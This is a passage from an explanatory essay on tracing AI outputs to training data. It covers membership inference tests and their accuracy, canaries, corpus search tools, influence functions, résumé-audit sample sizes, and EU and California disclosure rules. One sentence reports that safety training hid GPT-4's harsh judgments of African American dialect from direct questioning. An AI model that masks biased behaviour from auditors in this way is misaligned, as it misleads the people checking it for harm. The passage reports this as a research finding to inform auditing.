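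In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had scraped reached a class settlement that offered them a share in the company's future value instead of a fixed sum. A federal appeals court vacated the settlement in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges said a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed before the lower court approved such "meager" benefits. The judges also thought the deal served largely to preserve the lawyers' chance of a big payday, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*.

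Clearview's results link to the web pages where it found the photographs, so someone who obtains their own results can see which pages exposed them. The company can delete those entries without retraining its software.

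## Why it is hard to trace an output back to the data

Unlike a Clearview search result, an answer that a chatbot generates from its training has no link to its source. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that police once charged Nora Telfer with theft. Anyone who wants to hold the developer responsible has to find out whether the newspaper report was in the training data, how often the chatbot repeats the charge, and whether it does so because of the report.

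| Question | Access that answers it | What an outsider can conclude without that access |
|---|---|---|
| What is in the data? | The training corpus, or a searchable index of it | That a passage was in the corpus, if the model recites enough of it word for word |
| How does the model behave? | Many outputs, and ideally the weights, which allow finer measurements | Little beyond single anecdotes |
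| Did the data cause the behaviour? | The corpus, the training code and the means to train again without the data in question | That the data and the behaviour match, or an estimate of the effect |

Much of the evidence on AI bias and privacy covers either the training data or the model's outputs, but not both. Hong and colleagues, for example, audited the CommonPool dataset and established what it contains, but they could not tell whether any popular commercial model had trained on it, because companies often keep their training data secret. Some people who posted in the dataset's code repository mentioned downloading it for a company but did not make clear how it would be used. Audits with matched résumés show how a model treats different names, but not why.

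Even researchers who have the training data may be unable to identify the cause. Gadhia and Hoyle searched Olmo 3's post-training examples and still could not explain the model's shift towards women. Retraining a model without the suspect data gives better evidence, but one new model is not enough. Yahia and colleagues found that copies that differ only in their random seed can have quite different bias scores, so a fair comparison needs several models trained with the data and several trained without it.

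### Membership inference

Someone who has a model but not its training corpus can use membership inference to try to tell whether a given item was in the corpus. The method relies on the fact that training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text.

To test whether the report about Telfer was in the corpus, an investigator runs it through the model and records the probability of each token given the ones before it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the report's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Court news full of stock phrases has a low loss in any good model, so the investigator has to allow for how predictable the report would be anyway. One way is to subtract the report's loss in a reference model, which is a second model trained on other data. If the loss is 2.4 in the chatbot and 2.9 in the reference model,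 the report's score is −0.5. The investigator chooses a threshold, say −0.4, and treats any text with a lower score as part of the corpus.

Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the corpus as more likely to be a member than a random text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five tests for whether a passage was in a model's training data. They ran them on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using passages from the training and test sets of seven parts of The Pile. No test scored above 0.6 on any part except computer code from GitHub.

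The main reason is probably that developers train models on enormous corpora only about once, so each page changes the model only slightly. The tests did better on models trained on the same data several times. Text outside the training set also resembles text inside it. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia passage from outside the training set also appeared inside it. Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GitHub had the most (76.9 per cent) and was the only source on which the tests did fairly well.

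The tests also failed on lightly edited text. When the team changed a few tokens in a training passage, it often scored as less likely to be training data than passages that were new. This is a serious weakness for privacy, because a copy of the report with two words changed contains the same accusation.

Personal information is no easier to detect. Luo and colleagues ran eight tests on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses. The scores mostly fell between 0.50 and 0.60, with an average of 0.525 for English. These figures slightly overstate the tests' performance because the team replaced any score below 0.5 with its mirror image above 0.5 (0.45 would become 0.55), so chance errors in either direction count as success. The results support the team's conclusion that existing tests do not work for this purpose. The team also takes them as a sign that the privacy risk is limited, but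 this is less certain because a weak test can miss memorization.

### What a stronger test can detect

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a much stronger test, which compares the target model with many reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this test by training more than 4,000 models on web text from C4.

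Most of the attacks used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same collection, so about 64 of them trained on any given page. The losses on that page form two clusters, one from the models that trained on it and one from the rest. The investigator checks which cluster the target model's loss fits better.

| Target model | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | One pass through the data | 0.699 |
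| 1 billion parameters | One pass through the data | 0.553 |
| 44 million parameters | One pass through the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters | Two passes through half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters | Ten passes through the data | 0.797 |

The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained in the ordinary way, with a single pass over a corpus matched to the model's size. It was more likely to detect text that a model had trained on recently. An outsider could not run this test on a commercial model because it requires training dozens of similar models, so the results are most useful as a rough upper limit on how well tests that need less computing can perform.

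A test can correctly identify a page as training data even when the model is unlikely to repeat its text. Of the 1,000 pages that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

Weak signals can add up, however. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) pooled evidence from many paragraphs and reported successful tests on whole documents and collections. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 on one paragraph. If the scores follow a bell curve and the paragraphs are independent, averaging the scores of 100 paragraphs raises the AUC to about 0.90. A publisher with thousands of pages can use this method, but Telfer has only one short report to test.

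### False accusations

An AUC does not show the false positive rate, which is the number that matters most in a dispute. This rate is the share of texts from outside the corpus that the test wrongly places in it. Suppose an investigator checks 10,000 pages, of which 100 were in the corpus. If the test catches 10 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 10 pages correctly and 99 wrongly. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging a test by how many members it finds when its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent or lower. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to existing tests that limits the expected share of wrong flags.

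*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can establish the false positive rate for a commercial model. The rate is how often the report about Telfer would still score −0.5 or lower if the developer trained the same model many times without it. To measure it, someone would have to train those models, which requires the corpus, the training method and a great deal of money.

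Investigators use substitutes, such as articles published after the model's training ended, which cannot be in the corpus. But newer articles cover different events in different words, so the test may only distinguish old text from new. Duan and colleagues think this explains the high scores in some earlier research.

Even an unpublished draft of the same article is a flawed comparison, because other sites quote the published version and not the draft. A model trained on those quotations could give the published version a low loss without having trained on the newspaper's own page. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that closely resemble training items, and described how a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

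This objection is more damaging to the newspaper than to Telfer, because the newspaper has to prove that the developer copied its page, while she mainly needs to know that the accusation reached the model from somewhere.

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. A publisher can add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to a page before posting it. If the developer never trained on the page, the real number should do no better than any of the billion possible ones. The chance that it will be among the 1,000 with the lowest loss is then at most

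1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

This holds regardless of what else is in the corpus, as long as the publisher chose the number at random and independently of the model. Watermarks hidden in the text can provide similar proof. Extraction can too, because a model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly trained on some copy of it.

Old news reports rarely contain anything that would let someone trace an output back to them. A report from 2015 has no canary (a random number planted in a text to make it traceable), and a sentence like "Police charged Telfer with theft" is too short to identify a particular source. Canaries also fail if the model never memorizes them, which is likely for a number that appears only once.

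### Searching the corpus for matching text

Data attribution means estimating which training items caused a given output. When the full corpus is available, the simplest approach is to search it for the output's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for Olmo models. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

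The tool is fast because its makers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can then find the longest match for any part of an answer without reading the whole corpus. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space.

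The search is fast, but its top matches are only moderately relevant on average. A language model, whose ratings broadly agreed with a human expert's, gave the top document for each answer an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues also warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an output or as evidence that the output is true. A chatbot might have learned about Telfer from a different page and happened to use the newspaper's phrasing.

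Rewording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code after renaming the variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a standard ranking measure. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. Prose has the same problem, since "she was once accused of stealing" shares no long phrase with "police charged Telfer with theft". Text matching is even less suited to tracing stereotypes, because no single sentence in the corpus is the source when a model makes every nurse a woman.

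### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if the developer removed a training document and trained again. It uses gradients. A text's gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how the loss on that text changes as the weight changes. The basic formula is

influence = ∇*L*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document)

Here ∇*L* is a gradient, and the Hessian *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, other documents keep the weights from moving much, so one document has less effect.

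In a toy model with two weights, the document's gradient might be (2, 1) and the output's (1, 3). If the curvature is 2 for one weight and 10 for the other, with no interaction between them, the influence is

(2 × 1)/2 + (1 × 3)/10 = 1.3

Dividing by the number of training documents gives the estimated rise in the output's loss from removing one document. For a million documents, that is 0.0000013. Removing one document can easily change the loss less than retraining with a different random seed does.

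The mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point. The method also treats documents one at a time. If the accusation against Telfer appears on ten websites, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all ten would stop the model from repeating it.

A large model has billions of parameters, so its full Hessian would have more entries than any computer could store. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed the gradients enough to rank all 365 million passages that an eight-billion-parameter model had trained on. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed them further and handled a model with 70 billion parameters. Their most compact index for that model took up 334 gibibytes, and they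 ran 1,000 queries on it in under four minutes.

That index covered only 3.8 million post-training examples. If storage grew in proportion, an index of the 3.2 billion documents behind Olmo 2 would need about 300 terabytes. A large company could afford the disks, but it would also have to calculate a gradient for every document. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their smaller index was costly to build.

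Researchers can check these estimates directly only in small experiments. Li and colleagues removed 50 randomly chosen documents, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained a small model 50 times for each removal. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was about 0.40, so the estimates were informative but far from reliable.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the sentences ranked as most influential on a model's output are related to that output. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus with certain sentences removed. They then picked out the facts that only the full model had learned, presumably because of the sentences the other model lacked. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the most influential sentences should mention both places. At most 35 per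 cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both items in the fact. For four points of grammar, the best results ranged from 30 to 86 per cent.

In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact named only one of the two things the fact connects. That is not necessarily an error, because Chang and colleagues found that although a simple keyword search was better than their method at finding passages that state a fact, the passages their method chose did more to raise the probability that the model would state it. The pages that support a claim may therefore differ from the pages that make a model produce it. Hundreds of other arrest reports, from which a chatbot learned how such stories go, might influence its answer about Telfer as much as the report that names her.

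Models are most likely to memorize information that is repeated in their training data, but repetition also makes the source documents harder to identify. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents containing invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. One popular method found about 90 per cent of those documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but under 10 per cent when each appeared in 50. The share found by another method fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

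Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to averaging across all the words in a document, because only a few carry the fact and the rest obscure their effect. They raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points by changing how the methods calculate gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words. Attribution may therefore improve quickly, although the experiment used short, artificial facts taught in later training. For now, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using influence scores to assign responsibility could lead to unfair payments and unwarranted blame.

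### The limits of testing outputs

Testing how a model behaves requires much less access than tracing its outputs back to the data, and most of the evidence about bias in hiring comes from such tests. But the results depend on the prompt. In the studies of résumés and dialect, bias changed with the wording of the job advertisement and with whether a model judged two texts together or separately. An audit that uses one prompt may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with the prompts that employers write.

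Companies can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an auditor who repeats a test six months later may be testing a different model. Safety training can hide bias from direct questions. An auditor who only asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans would have missed the harsh judgments it produced about their dialect. Testing the bare model can also mislead, because it will overstate the harm to users if the product's filters reliably block the harmful output.

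Auditing real decisions for discrimination requires knowing which group each person belongs to. European law allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion or health only under limited exceptions, such as explicit consent. Without such data, discrimination may be impossible to measure. Workday says this problem affects the age claim in the *Mobley* case. Auditors can guess traits from names, but this mislabels some people and creates a sensitive record about everyone else. They can also test a system with invented applicants, which avoids these problems but doesn't show what happened to real applicants.

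### How many résumés a two-point gap requires

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours white applicants over Black ones by two percentage points. She makes pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and asks the model whether to interview each candidate. A pair scores +1 if the model accepts only the white candidate, −1 if it accepts only the Black candidate, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average score is the gap between the two groups' interview rates.

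Let *g* be the true gap, *d* the share of pairs in which the answers differ, and *n* the number of pairs. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the measured gap, is

√[(*d* − *g*²) / *n*]

The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Together these require a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

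*n* ≈ 2.8² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

In Gao, Jiang and Yan's audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the answers differed in about 6 per cent of pairs. At that rate (*d* = 0.06), and with *g* = 0.02, the auditor needs about 1,170 pairs.

| Pairs with different answers | Pairs needed for a two-point gap | Pairs needed for a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 1,170 | 4,700 |
| 20 per cent | 3,910 | 15,700 |
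| 40 per cent | 7,830 | 31,400 |

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If she reuses the same 50 résumés with new names, she has less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would give her. The calculation also assumes a single comparison. To test ten groups while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, she would need about 2,000 pairs for each group, even at the lowest rate of disagreement.

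A computer can easily write this many résumés, but real applicants are harder to find. If an employer interviews 10 per cent of applicants and only 300 come from a small ethnic group, the standard error for that group is 1.7 points. The auditor could then reliably detect only a gap of about five points, or half of the group's chance of an interview, so a finding of "no significant difference" would offer almost no reassurance.

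### What developers have to disclose

The EU and California now require developers to describe their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. They have to name large public datasets, describe their own crawlers and when they ran, and state whether they used data from users or other models. They must also list the domain names that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10 per cent, with a lighter rule for small firms. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose fines.

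Telfer could use the list to see whether a developer had scraped the regional newspaper, if the newspaper's site was large enough to appear. A small site that posts arrest photographs probably would not be listed. Even if a domain were listed, she could not tell whether the report about her survived filtering. The template also does not require a company to count errors in its data or measure how the data portrays different groups.

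Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including where the data came from, roughly how many items there are, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted works. The filings by OpenAI and Anthropic name no datasets. Almost any corpus of web pages contains personal information, so readers learn very little from a statement that a particular one does.

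xAI sued to overturn the Californian law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Voluntary disclosure varies widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, partly because the questions and the companies assessed had changed. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. The index measures openness rather than data quality, so a company could score well by documenting a badly skewed corpus.

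### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons not to publish a corpus. Choosing and filtering data is expensive, and a detailed description of the process would help competitors. Publication would also give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits, though that is hardly a reason for the public to favor secrecy. Privacy is a stronger argument, because releasing a scraped corpus would recirculate the passports and medical records in it. Knowing which data shape a model could also help people manipulate it, a risk that Sindlinger and colleagues mention alongside the benefits of attribution.

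Most of these reasons are much stronger arguments against publishing everything than against letting a regulator or an independent auditor search the corpus in confidence. An auditor could check, for example, how the corpus portrays women engineers without copying any pages. Retraining would still be expensive, but a developer could run small experiments for the auditor, with and without a disputed set of pages.

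People could also have a right to search the training data for their own names. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their open search tool makes personal information in the corpus easier to find. A company could limit this risk by asking people to prove their identity first, as OpenAI already does for removal requests. OpenAI says it has no index of people, but a text index would be enough to find a name, and the Olmo tool searches trillions of tokens on a single server. A search for Nora Telfer's name would also return pages about everyone else who shares it, and would miss a page that called her only "a former shop assistant".
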